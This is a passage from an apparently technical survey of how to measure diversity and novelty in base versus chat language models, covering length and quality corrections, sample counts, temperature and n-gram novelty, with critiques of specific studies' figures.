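Embeddings have a different problem. Cheng and colleagues note that an embedding has a fixed size however long the text is, and that the model often produces it by averaging, which can hide variety. Suppose that an answer's embedding is simply the average of its sentences' embeddings, and that every sentence expresses a different idea and has a similarity of 0.70 to every other. Two answers of one sentence each are then 0.30 apart. Two answers of five sentences each have a similarity of

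(5 × 0.70) / (1 + 4 × 0.70) = 0.92,

so they are only 0.08 apart, although no two of the ten sentences share an idea. Real embedding models are more complicated than this, but the calculation shows why two long answers on one topic can look nearly identical.

Strict equivalence judges err in the opposite direction, because longer answers contain more details that might differ. If each detail has a 5% chance of breaking the match, two answers with the same main idea and two details each match 90% of the time. With 20 details each, they match only 36% of the time. A chat model that pads its river metaphor with explanation could therefore score as less diverse when measured by embeddings but more diverse when measured by the judge.

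Length also affects measures that use the model's own probabilities. An answer's total entropy is summed over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length, while the average per token may fall. Cheng and colleagues split the total into uncertainty about the answer's length and uncertainty about its content at a given length. They found that base models' longer answers tended to be more predictable per token, but this was less often true of fine-tuned models. Even after they allowed for length, fine-tuning generally reduced uncertainty, whether they weighted all tokens equally or all answers equally, though the size of the reduction depended heavily on the task.

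### Several ideas in one long answer

Long answers may also contain variety that comparisons between answers miss. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that the apparent loss of diversity is "largely explained by quality control and information aggregation". In their view, post-training removes useless answers and combines into one answer what the base model would spread across several.

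The experiments used two sets of questions that allow more than one good answer. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth. LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions, such as "Why can parrots talk?". The main comparison was between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The base model also received a prompt containing three example questions with answers written by people. Each model answered each question five times at temperature 0.5, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

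To measure self-similarity, they reduced each answer to a set of word stems, leaving out common words such as "the". They then divided the number of stems two answers share by the number that appear in either.

| Questions | Model | Average words | Helpfulness | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Base | 37 | 2.21 | 0.17 |
| | Base with examples | 203 | 4.00 | 0.23 |
| | Chat | 412 | 4.78 | 0.36 |
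| LIMA-OE | Base | 149 | 3.08 | 0.11 |
| | Base with examples | 261 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
| | Chat | 552 | 4.94 | 0.34 |

The chat model's answers were longer, better and more alike. To find out what information they left out, Lake and colleagues compared each chat answer on LIMA-OE with five base answers to the same question. GPT-4 judged how much of each base answer's information the chat answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of information that the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat answer contained.

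On ConflictingQA, GPT-4 classified every answer as yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model's answers shifted strongly towards "both" and were more consistent from one sample to the next. This is the change described in the paper's title, from distributional pluralism (variety across a model's answers) to Overton pluralism (several reasonable views within one answer).

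A second set of experiments tested whether a prompt could make the base model write like the chat model. The most informative prompt included a summary of the chat model's own answer to the question. On LIMA-OE, the base model's answers had an average similarity of 0.28 to the chat answer, and the best match among five had a similarity of 0.33. Two chat answers had an average similarity of 0.34 to each other. Lake and colleagues take the closeness of 0.33 and 0.34 as evidence that post-training selects from what the base model can already write. The imitation was good, but comparing a best case with an average makes it look closer than it was. These experiments also ran in the opposite direction from a recovery test, which would test whether the chat model can still produce the base model's range.

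### Testing the aggregation argument

Self-similarity rose partly because the answers were longer. If two answers draw their words at random from 300 stems related to the topic, their expected overlap is about 0.03 when each has 20 words and 0.32 when each has 200. The chat model's answers on ConflictingQA were eleven times as long as the base model's, so some of the increase from 0.17 to 0.36 would have occurred even without a loss of variety.

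Length does not fully explain the differences in self-similarity. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on ConflictingQA averaged only 98 words but had a self-similarity of 0.45, higher than the much longer Llama 2 Chat answers. The paper's appendix allows a comparison within one model family at similar lengths. When the Mistral base model was prompted with three similar questions and the chat model's answers to them, its ConflictingQA answers averaged 171 words, with a self-similarity of 0.28. The chat version's answers averaged 178 words, with a self-similarity of 0.35. On LIMA-OE, the base model's answers averaged 341 words and scored 0.30, while the chat version's averaged 392 words and scored 0.29. The chat version's answers were therefore more self-similar on the disputed questions but not on the open-ended ones. The examples may have made the base model's answers more uniform, so this comparison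 could understate the gap on ConflictingQA and hide one on LIMA-OE.

The coverage test is the stronger part of the argument, but its quality score has a weakness. GPT-4 gave full marks for helpfulness only to answers that fully helped the user, so a base answer with one unusual but valuable point might score low because it was incomplete. The test would then not count the missing point as a loss.

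Even if the chat answer contains everything useful, its value depends on how many people read the answers. Suppose a question has ten good ideas. The base model gives one at random in each answer, and the chat model lists the same five every time. Someone who reads a single answer gets one idea from the base model and five from the chat model. A reader would need seven base-model answers to expect more than five different ideas. But if a hundred people each read one answer, together they will almost certainly see all ten ideas from the base model and only five from the chat model.

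Lake and colleagues are therefore right about a single user who wants advice, but their argument doesn't address the concern that many users will receive the same advice. It also doesn't help someone who wants to simulate a population, because a hundred answers of "both" don't show how many people would say yes.

It also doesn't extend easily to creative writing. One answer about colds can combine rest, fluids and painkillers, but a story that combined five plots wouldn't be a useful substitute for five stories. The paper includes no tests on stories or jokes, and its stated limitations include relying on two sets of English questions and models with at most 7 billion parameters.

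### Answers that offer a menu

A chat model can answer a creative request with a menu of several works to choose from. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers were menus, usually with an introduction such as "here are a few metaphors". Only five of the 15 models wrote menus. Menus made up 86% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and none of the five OpenAI models wrote any.

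Answers that offer a menu of several metaphors greatly increase the effective number of ideas. It was 6.23 with every metaphor included, and 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave only one. A compromise is to keep only the first metaphor from each menu, which gives about 2.6, calculated from the published counts. The 6.23 figure suits a user who reads the whole menu, and the 2.6 figure suits a program that uses only the first item. Dropping the menus is harder to justify when comparing models, because it removes most of the answers from some models.

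A single model can dominate such a count. *Artificial Hivemind* shared 2,150 time-metaphor answers, including 50 from Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote brainstorming lists. Those 50 answers were 2% of the total but supplied 37% of the recorded comparisons. Removing them lowered the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

In a recovery test, the prompt may lead the model to give a menu of several answers instead of a single answer. If the tester counts every item, the prompted model has several chances per call to produce a different answer, while direct prompting has only one. The tester should count how many responses in each condition are menus, then treat those menus as lists and apply the same corrections for answers that come from one call.

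### Length checks in two studies

Of the prompts that Schaeffer and colleagues reworded, the poet prompt had the largest gain but the shortest answers (median length 0.74 times the original). The prompt that asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain had the longest answers (3.01 times the original). Across the 60 combinations of prompt and topic, gains in average embedding distance tended to be smaller when answers were longer (rank correlation −0.43 within models and −0.34 for the pooled answers). Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that length cannot explain the gains.

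Shorter answers might still have contributed to the measured increase in diversity. If embeddings blur the differences between long answers, prompts that shorten answers should appear to add more diversity, which matches the results. The unexpected-domain prompt is better evidence of a real increase, because embedding diversity rose even though answers tripled in length, which should have lowered the score.

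Karouzos and colleagues compared answer length with diversity across 15 tasks. Answers to one set of mathematics problems averaged 137 words and had an embedding diversity of 0.128, while answers to a set of questions about common misconceptions averaged 142 words and had a diversity of 0.262. The rank correlation between length and diversity across all the tasks is only about 0.15. They conclude that length does not explain the ranking of the models.

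That conclusion does not follow, because the lengths are averages over all 13 models. Tasks with longer answers are not consistently more or less diverse, but within a single task, the models that gave longer answers may still have scored lower.

They also argue that summarisation controls for length because it limits how long answers can be. Embedding diversity fell sharply on summarisation tasks, for example from 0.451 in the base model to 0.092 in the final Think model on one set of news summaries. But answers to the Reddit summarisation task averaged 283 words, which is long for a summary of a post, so the limit was evidently loose.

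### Ways to correct for length

The simplest correction is to put a word limit in the prompt. This works best when the limit suits the task, as with a one-sentence metaphor. A tight limit may remove the details that make stories different, and models don't always follow it. *Controlled Diversity* (2025) describes a model trained to write answers of a requested length. When asked for 10 characters, a length outside its training, it wrote 74. Current chat models probably do better, but a base model may not follow the instruction at all. For the base model, the tester can instead use examples of the right length or a clear stopping point. The direct prompt should also include the limit, so that the limit doesn't contribute to the measured difference between prompts.

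Truncation is easier to apply equally because the tester cuts every answer at the same number of words. But this can remove a story's twist or the last items of a list, and it gives more weight to openings, where chat models often repeat themselves. Truncation is reasonable for distinct-n and the compression ratio, which need equal amounts of text. Keeping the whole answer is usually better for counting ideas.

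Matching compares only answers of similar length. Without it, selecting texts for diversity can favor shorter ones. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) had two chat models write short stories and then redraft them to be more varied. An existing selection method that ignored length chose stories that were, on average, 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected. When they required the chosen and rejected stories in each pair to be within five words of each other in length, the average difference fell to about one word. They also propose the Diversity Decile, which ranks a text against others of the same length. The paper's diversity scores measure variety within a single text, but the same matching works for pairs of answers.

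Matching discards data, sometimes a lot of it. Before selection, the differences in length between drafts had a standard deviation of 11 words. If they followed a normal curve, only about a third of the pairs would be within five words of each other. The problem is worse when the two models' answer lengths hardly overlap. On ConflictingQA, where base answers average 37 words and chat answers average 412, matching would compare unusually long base answers with unusually short chat answers, and neither would represent what the model normally writes.

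Regression keeps all the data. The tester calculates a diversity score for each prompt and condition, then fits

score = a + b × chat + c × log(length) + d × chat × log(length),

where chat is 1 for the prompted chat model and 0 for the base model. The last term lets length affect the two models differently, which Cheng and colleagues' results on entropy suggest it may. The estimated difference at a given length is then b + d × log(length). If the models' lengths barely overlap, however, this estimate relies on extending a fitted line to lengths that one of them never produced. The adjustment can also remove part of what the tester wants to measure. If post-training makes a model less varied by teaching it to cover everything in one long answer, length is part of how the loss occurs.

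Dividing a score by the number of words is a poor substitute for any of these methods, because few scores are proportional to length. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) notes that this does not reliably normalise scores from language-model judges, and instead penalises changes in length during training. It also acknowledges that variation in length can be a desirable kind of diversity, which any strict control for length removes.

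For advice and factual questions, it is usually best to split each answer into separate claims and group similar claims. The tester can then report how many ideas an average answer contains and how many different ideas appear across all the answers. This avoids combining several points into one embedding or counting a list of five suggestions as a single idea. The main drawbacks are that it requires extra judging and that the tester must decide what counts as one claim. Splitting doesn't suit stories, because their events only make sense together.

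Plotting the number of different ideas against the number of words read also helps. In the earlier example with ten ideas, suppose each base answer takes 40 words and each chat answer takes 200. After 200 words, a reader has seen an average of 4.1 different ideas from the base model and five from the chat model. After 400 words, the base model has given an average of 6.5, and the chat model has repeated its five.

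## Adjusting for answer quality

A base model that stops mid-answer or changes the subject can score as more diverse than a model that writes six good metaphors, because failed answers rarely resemble each other or the good ones. Correcting for length doesn't fix this, since an off-topic answer, such as a blog footer, can be as long as a metaphor.

Even a low failure rate can noticeably inflate measured diversity. In the running example, two usable metaphors with different ideas are 0.30 apart, and any pair that includes an unusable text is 0.89 apart. A model that fails 10% of the time has a failure in 19% of its pairs, which raises its mean distance from 0.30 to 0.41, an increase of more than a third, with no new ideas. A prompt for variety can raise a chat model's mean distance in the same way if it pushes the model off topic.

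Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, keep the two properties apart. Validity is the probability that the model gives a valid answer. Diversity is

exp(H) / |V|,

where |V| is the number of valid answers that exist and H is the entropy of the model's valid answers alone. Suppose a question has ten valid answers, and a model gives one of them 80% of the time, spread evenly over four. Its validity is 0.8 and its diversity is 0.4. GPT-5.5, which they found repeatedly names Valparaíso when a user asks for a random city, has high validity and very low diversity. Nobody can list every valid metaphor, so for open-ended writing the tester reports exp(H), the effective number, without dividing it.

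### Filtering, weighting and equal quality

The simplest remedy is to discard unusable answers and score the diversity of the rest. This requires a quality threshold, and answers just below it count for nothing. Weighting each answer's contribution by a quality score avoids this sharp cutoff. A utility score such as NoveltyBench's utility-k does this for a list of answers.

A tester can also compare models of equal quality. Karouzos and colleagues happened to have two that were both about 49% accurate on algebra problems: Olmo 3 Think without its written reasoning, and a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The embedding diversity of their correct answers was 0.055 for the first and 0.119 for the second, so quality cannot explain the difference. The second model also gained more from a majority vote over 16 answers (15 percentage points against 7).

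Filtering usually leaves sets of different sizes. To correct for this, the tester calculates how many ideas a smaller random sample would contain. If a set has N usable answers, nᵢ of which express idea i, then m answers drawn from it contain on average

Σ [1 − C(N − nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)]

different ideas, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In the running example, the base model has four usable answers, so the comparison uses four of the prompted chat model's six. Four of those six are about flowing water, so any selection of four includes that idea. The thief and the sculptor each have a 4/6 chance of being selected. The average number of distinct ideas is therefore 1 + 4/6 + 4/6, or about 2.33. The table compares this with other ways of scoring the same texts.

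| What the tester scores | Base model | Prompted chat model | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas in all six texts, failures included | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Usable ideas from six attempts | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Ideas in four usable answers | 4 | 2.33 | 58% |
| Embedding distance between usable answers | 0.30 | 0.24 | 80% |
| Embedding distance × both quality scores, over all pairs | 0.12 | 0.24 | 200% |

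The 50% is wrong because it counts the base model's blog footer and stutter as ideas. The 75% is the right figure for comparing how many ideas come back from six calls to each model, since the base model's two failures have already used up two of its chances to produce an idea. The 58% is the right figure for comparing how varied the good answers are, which is closer to the claim that prompting restores the base model's variety.

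In the last row, usable texts have a quality of 1 and the others 0. Two thirds of the base model's texts are usable, but only 6 of its 15 pairs consist of two usable texts, so multiplying each pair's distance by both texts' scores removes 60% of the possible distance. A prompted model can therefore appear to recover twice the base model's diversity with fewer ideas.

With real samples, the tester should compare equal numbers of usable answers for each prompt. If the base model gives 12 usable answers to a prompt and the prompted model gives 57, the tester compares the 12 with only 12 of the 57. Twelve answers may be too few to reveal rare ideas, though, so collecting more samples from the base model is usually better. If 20% of its answers are usable, getting 30 usable ones takes about 150 calls.

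### Testing programs by running them

Deciding which answers are usable and which are equivalent normally requires a judge. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, avoided the need for one by asking models for computer programs. They adapted 108 competition problems so that each described the input but not what to do with it. In one task, the input is sets of four real numbers, and the model may write any function that processes them. Each model wrote 32 programs per task.

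They then ran every program on a fixed set of test inputs. A program is valid if it returns a result for every input without an error, and two valid programs are equivalent if all their results are identical. Effective semantic diversity is

number of different valid programs / number of programs sampled.

If 20 of 32 programs run and 8 of those repeat another program's results, the score is 12/32, or 0.38. A program that crashes or differs from another only in its variable names doesn't raise the score.

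The comparison covered Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and several post-trained versions of each, including the Tülu models. The base models were 2.29 standard deviations more diverse than the preference-tuned ones when measured by embedding distance. But the preference-tuned models scored higher on effective semantic diversity, by 1.29 standard deviations over the base models and 0.77 over models with supervised fine-tuning alone.

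However, when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the fine-tuned ones. The preference-tuned models' advantage came from writing more programs that run. This helps someone who wants many different working programs from a fixed number of calls, but it does not show that preference tuning widened the range of programs a model writes.

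The standard for validity is also very low. A function that always returns 1 and one that always returns 2 would both count as valid, and as different from each other. The comparison includes the type of each result, so the integer 1 and the decimal 1.0 would count as different too. Shypula and colleagues found that their main results held when they required every program to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers. This requirement rules out differences of type but still allows trivial programs. A stricter standard, such as requiring a program to do something a user might want, could change the ranking in either direction.

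### How many samples per prompt

The number of samples can decide which model wins. Suppose that a base model gives a usable answer 20% of the time, spread evenly over 50 ideas, and a chat model does so 90% of the time, spread over 5. These are the average numbers of different usable ideas:

| Samples | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 32 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 5.0 |

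The chat model is ahead until about 26 samples, after which its further samples add nothing new. So a finding that chat models are more diverse "once quality counts" applies only to the number of samples tested. Shypula and colleagues used 32 samples in their test on programs, and a larger number might have favoured the base models.

Shypula and colleagues point out another problem with dividing by the number of samples. The number of different programs grows more slowly than the number of samples, so the same model gets a lower score from a larger set. When filtering out invalid programs left sets of different sizes, they switched to the share of pairs that differ. That share does not fall with sample size, but it is a poor measure of rare ideas.

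The pairwise formula is also flawed if the set still includes failures, because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. Sixteen identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 256/496, or 0.52, while 32 identical working programs would score 0. Filtering out the failures first or giving mixed pairs a distance of 0 would avoid this.

### Stories scored by a language model

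Stories can't be run like programs, so Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of stories written for 100 fiction prompts and the similarity of pairs of stories. They then multiplied the difference between two stories by both quality scores, as in the last row of the metaphor table. The results below are for the Llama 3.1 family with no examples in the prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100.

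| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| 8B Tülu 3, fine-tuned only | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| 8B Tülu 3, final | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| 8B Instruct (Meta) | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |
| 70B base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| 70B Tülu 3, fine-tuned only | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| 70B Tülu 3, final | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| 70B Instruct (Meta) | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

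Shypula and colleagues conclude that in creative writing, too, preference-tuned models have greater effective diversity than both base and fine-tuned models. The individual scores support a weaker claim. Across all model sizes and three kinds of prompt, preference-tuned Tülu models scored higher than their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons, but Meta's own chat models scored lower than their base models in 10 of 12. The preference-tuned Tülu models scored higher than the fine-tuned ones in 10 comparisons and lower in 11, which is hard to reconcile with the large advantage reported in the paper's statistical summary.

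The test itself may explain some of this. A quality score of 37 is suspiciously low for an 8-billion-parameter chat model, and with two examples in the prompt it fell to 24, below the base model's 29. A mismatch between the prompt and the format Meta's models are designed for could cause that. The base models were also sensitive to how the prompt was framed. Adding two examples lowered the 70-billion-parameter base model's effective diversity from 18.0 to 10.1.

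The strength of the weighting matters as much. Multiplying by both quality scores greatly lowers a mediocre model's score. A milder rule would multiply each difference by the pair's average quality. Using the averages in the table, the 8-billion-parameter base model would then score roughly 0.322 × 69.7, or 22, and the final Tülu model roughly 0.907 × 24.8, also 22, so the final model's two-to-one lead would disappear. Neither rule is obviously correct, so a tester who weights by quality should report results for at least two strengths of weighting next to the unweighted score.

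### Variety among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues used filtering to ask how much of the lost diversity consisted of errors. From their Olmo 3 study, they took six tasks with checkable answers and calculated embedding diversity for all 16 answers to a prompt, then for the correct ones alone. The share of the loss that persists is

(base, correct − chat, correct) / (base, all − chat, all).

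If this is 100%, removing errors explains none of the loss. If it is 0%, removing errors explains all of it.

| Task | Base accuracy | Final Think and Instruct accuracy | Share of loss that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 45% | 79% and 82% | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 23% to 52% | 43% to 93% | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 19% | 44% and 38% | 38% |
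| HumanEval (short programs) | 18% | 91% and 81% | Under 10% |

They conclude that critics of diversity collapse and those who see mostly quality control, like Lake and colleagues, are each partly right, to a degree that depends on the task. The general point is convincing, but some of the percentages are questionable. On MBPP, the base model scored 0.291 for all answers and 0.196 for correct ones, while the final Think model scored 0.089 and 0.064. The drop for correct answers (0.132) is therefore 65% of the drop for all answers (0.202). The same calculation gives 62% for the final Instruct model. The published figure is 38%, which may average over more models. On the other tasks, the final models' scores also give somewhat higher shares than the published ones, up to 95% on IFEval.

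On HumanEval, the base model rarely solved a problem, so its correct answers probably come from the easiest ones, and easy problems may leave less room for variety. The chat models' correct answers come from nearly the whole set, so a fair comparison would include only problems that both models solved at least twice. Scoring matters here too, since the base model's accuracy on a single attempt is 1.6% in another table in the paper.

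Text embeddings are also a crude way to compare programs, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the correct programs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). They contrast Think's 0.53 on HumanEval with 0.89 for models that had reinforcement learning alone, but the second figure is from MBPP. On HumanEval, the base model scored 0.59, only slightly above Think. The gap was larger on MBPP, where the base model scored 0.93, Think 0.59 and Instruct 0.69.

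The stopping rule also affects diversity among correct answers. If a base model gives the right number and then continues into another exercise, the extra text raises the diversity of its correct answers, so some of the diversity loss that persists may be a loss of that irrelevant text.

### When the judge rejects the unusual

Metaphors and stories have no answer key. In Karouzos and colleagues' fiction test, GPT-4.1 mini preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time. Most of those verdicts are probably right, because base models often write badly. But the verdicts don't show how many of the base model's stories were usable, and a judge biased against odd stories would produce the same result. Karouzos and colleagues treat these scores as supplementary because such judges have known limits.

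If human raters favour familiar text, as the theory behind verbalized sampling holds, a reward model trained on their ratings will also score such text higher. Using it as a filter would then remove the answers that post-training is supposed to have suppressed, and the base model would appear to have little worth recovering.

In the running example, suppose a judge accepts the river, the thief and the sculptor but finds a rubber band silly and a worm in an apple unpleasant. The base model's count of usable ideas drops from four to two, while the prompted chat model's stays at three. The recovery ratio therefore rises from 75% to 150%, even though neither model's answers have changed.

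*Forty Shades of Blue* has a quality gate that shows both the need for a filter and the risk. During training, an answer earns a reward for being different only if its quality score reaches

lowest + α × (highest − average),

where the three scores come from five answers the chat model gave to the same prompt before training. Without such a gate, a model could earn the reward with irrelevant or malformed text. The bar also adjusts to the prompt, so a hard request doesn't fail every answer. But a chat model that has already collapsed sets the standard, and the paper says openly that answers that are "merely more unusual" are meant to earn no credit for it. That may be sensible in training. In a recovery test, it assumes that the chat model's idea of a good answer is the right one.

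A tester can reduce the problem by asking the judge about specific faults instead of overall quality. For a metaphor about time, the judge can check whether the answer is a complete sentence, concerns time, and compares time to something. The worm passes all three checks and the blog footer fails. The tester should hide which model wrote each answer, then read a sample of the rejected answers from both models and count those that are strange but usable. If the judge rejects many more of these from the base model, the filter is biasing the comparison and a person should label the answers instead.

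When quality is a matter of taste, no pass mark is neutral, so the tester can report the result at two: a low one that removes only broken and irrelevant text, and a higher one. If prompting recovers 60% of the base model's diversity at the low pass mark and 110% at the high one, the prompted model has matched the base model's conventional good answers but not its odd ones. That will suit some readers, but not a novelist looking for a strange image.

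### Comparing across temperatures

A model's answer quality also varies with temperature. Wang and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B at default settings, which gives one point for each model on a plot of diversity against quality. Neither model is better on both measures. Sampling each model at several temperatures gives a curve for each instead of a point.

The curve may not slope evenly. Suppose that at one step a model gives 90% of the probability to one good token, splits 5% evenly among ten other good tokens, and splits the last 5% evenly among a thousand bad ones. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 lowers the top token's probability to 36%. The other good tokens rise to a total of 11%, but the bad ones rise to 53%, so the model is now more likely to pick a bad token than a good one.

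Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this shape in real models. They took the possible next tokens at a point in an answer, had the model finish the text after each one, and asked a judge whether the result was valid. In one story by Qwen3.5-35B, valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking, with valid ones still appearing tens of thousands of places from the top. Discarding unlikely tokens, as top-p does, therefore always removes some valid ones. The damage also builds up over an answer. If each step is safe 95% of the time, only 36% of 20-token answers are safe at every step. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that a higher temperature often reduces how much of the real range of text a model covers.

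Effective diversity tends to peak at a middle temperature. In Shypula and colleagues' programming test, it fell at both very low temperatures, where programs repeat, and very high ones, where they crash. A comparison of two models at the same temperature may therefore test one near its peak and the other far from it.

Some papers reduce the curve to a single number. *Control the Temperature* (2025) uses the area under it and checks its results with the average edit distance between correct answers only. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) uses hypervolume, the area of all combinations of diversity and quality that at least one setting equals or beats. It compared blends of base and chat model weights with the two original models run at different temperatures. With lexical diversity, the blends covered a significantly larger area than either original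 model in both families tested, so changing temperature alone did not reach the best available combinations.

Two models can have similar areas but reach different combinations of quality and diversity. Suppose a prompted chat model reaches a diversity of 0.2 at quality 0.9 and 0.3 at quality 0.7. Its area is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.25. A base model that reaches a diversity of 0.3 at quality 0.6 and 0.6 at quality 0.3 has an area of 0.27. The areas are almost equal, but the base model is unsuitable for a use that requires a quality of 0.7, and the chat model never reaches a diversity of 0.6.

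It is more useful to plot both curves and compare the models' diversity at a quality level both can reach, then repeat the comparison at one or two other levels. If the curves share no quality level, the tester cannot calculate a recovery ratio at equal quality. The tester can still filter for good answers and compare the base model's few with an equal number from the chat model.

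## Measuring novelty against existing text

Measures of diversity compare a model's answers with one another, while measures of novelty compare them with text outside the set, such as the training data, the web or the model's usual answers.

Diversity and novelty can occur separately. Six metaphors that compare time to a river, a thief, a healer, a teacher, money and an arrow are diverse, but most readers have seen all of them before. If a model answers "Time is a kettle with no lid" six times, the metaphor may be new, but the set has no diversity. NoveltyBench, despite its name, counts different answers and does not check whether any of them is new.

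### Word sequences missing from the training data

A common way to measure novelty is to look up an answer's n-grams in a large collection of text, ideally the model's own training data:

originality = number of n-grams not in the collection / number of n-grams in the answer.

"Time is a river that never stops" contains four sequences of four words. If the collection contains all of them except "river that never stops", its originality is 1/4. "Hours slide past like water downhill" contains three such sequences. If the collection contains none of them, its originality is 1, although the idea is just as old.

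Sampling settings also affect this score. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) reports that temperatures of 0.9 or lower and top-p values of 0.95 or lower made a model repeat much longer strings from its training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that every change in sampling that raised novelty also lowered quality. But it used predictability as a proxy for quality, and new text is inherently less predictable, so part of that trade-off comes from the measure itself.

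Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine originality, o, with a separate quality score, q, by taking their harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × o × q / (o + q).

The combined score stays close to the lower of originality and quality. Text with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.1 gets only 0.18, while text with 0.5 for each gets 0.5.

They tested models whose training data anyone can search, and used sequences of four to six words because nearly all shorter ones occur in the training data and nearly all longer ones don't. The models wrote one answer to each of 250 prompts in three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with unusual tools. Base models also saw five examples of the task. GPT-4o scored the quality, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter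 OLMo model with sequences of five words:

| Task | Model | Quality | Originality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Base | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| | Chat | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Lines of poetry | Base | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| | Chat | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Tool use | Base | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| | Chat | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The last column averages the scores of individual answers, so it is lower than the harmonic mean of the two averages before it.

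The chat model scored higher than the base model on everything. This doesn't contradict the evidence for diversity collapse, because the experiment used only one answer per prompt and so could not detect repetition. A chat model that always gave the same novel line of poetry would score very well. The comparison also covers only one pair of base and chat models, as Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge. Their claim that models write less novel text than people is weaker for the stories, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories.

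They then tried two prompts on the chat model. One asked for rare, high-quality output. The other, denial prompting, ran for three rounds. After each round, GPT-4o listed the concepts in the answer, and the next prompt forbade them. On stories, denial prompting raised the share of unseen six-word sequences from 0.68 to 0.73 but lowered quality from 0.85 to 0.74. Both prompts slightly improved the combined score for stories and poetry and reduced it for tool use.

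However, the score is a poor test of denial prompting because it counts strings of words, while the prompt forbids concepts such as themes and character arcs. A story with a new theme in ordinary language would not score higher. A later version of the paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds the OLMo 2 models. It attributes the benefit of post-training to better quality and again finds that prompting has a much smaller effect.

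### Rebuilding a text from web fragments

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a text someone could assemble from pieces of existing web pages. L-uniqueness is the share of a text's words that do not belong to any sequence of L or more words that matches web text. The Creativity Index is the sum of L-uniqueness over a range of values of L.

Suppose the web contains "time is a river that never" but not the full sentence "Time is a river that never stops". At lengths of 5 and 6, six of the seven words belong to a match, so the L-uniqueness at each of those lengths is 1/7. At a length of 7, nothing matches, so the L-uniqueness is 1. The index is the sum over these three lengths, 1.29 out of a possible 3. The sentence about hours and water would score 3 if no five-word piece of it appeared online.

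To catch reworded copies, Lu and colleagues also count near matches, which they find by measuring the distance between the word embeddings of two passages. Including near matches matters for longer passages. At a length of 11, human text was 3.7% more unique than text from OLMo's chat version when counting only exact matches, and 16.3% more unique when counting both.

One study compared GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo before and after RLHF by having each model continue the first sentence of a passage from a novel. RLHF lowered the study's novelty index by 30.1% when only exact matches to web text were counted, but by only 8.9% when near matches were included. Most of the measured loss was therefore in wording. The index doesn't measure quality, and nonsense scores as novel because it rarely matches web text, so part of the loss may also come from the chat models writing less nonsense. In a separate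 test, instructions such as "be bold and creative" did not significantly change ChatGPT's score.

Padmakumar and colleagues found the opposite effect of post-training on originality from Lu and colleagues, even though both studies included OLMo. They suggest that the results differ because they searched the models' own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched RedPajama, a large general collection of web pages. That is possible, but the studies also used different tasks, and only one gave the base models examples. Scoring the same texts against both collections would show how much the choice of collection matters.

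In a third study, *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measure novelty by meaning. They retrieve the training passages closest in meaning to an answer and use human-written text to calibrate the scores. Instruction tuning increased novelty in the small SmolLM models. This supports Padmakumar and colleagues on the direction of the effect and suggests that the increase is not only in wording.

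For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can search the training data. If the collection used for comparison lacks some of that data, text copied from the missing part looks new. Lu and colleagues expected this to inflate GPT-4's score, because the RedPajama collection ended two years before GPT-4's training data did. They therefore built a substitute collection from text by three other chat models, and human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4 against it. A high score against this substitute means that a text differs from what other chatbots write, and a passage that GPT-4 had memorised from a private source could still pass as new.

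### Rare strings that are only errors

A string can be new because it is inventive or because it is wrong. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to closely read passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by OLMo models. A selected expression counted as creative only if the writers judged that it made sense alone, fitted the passage and was original.

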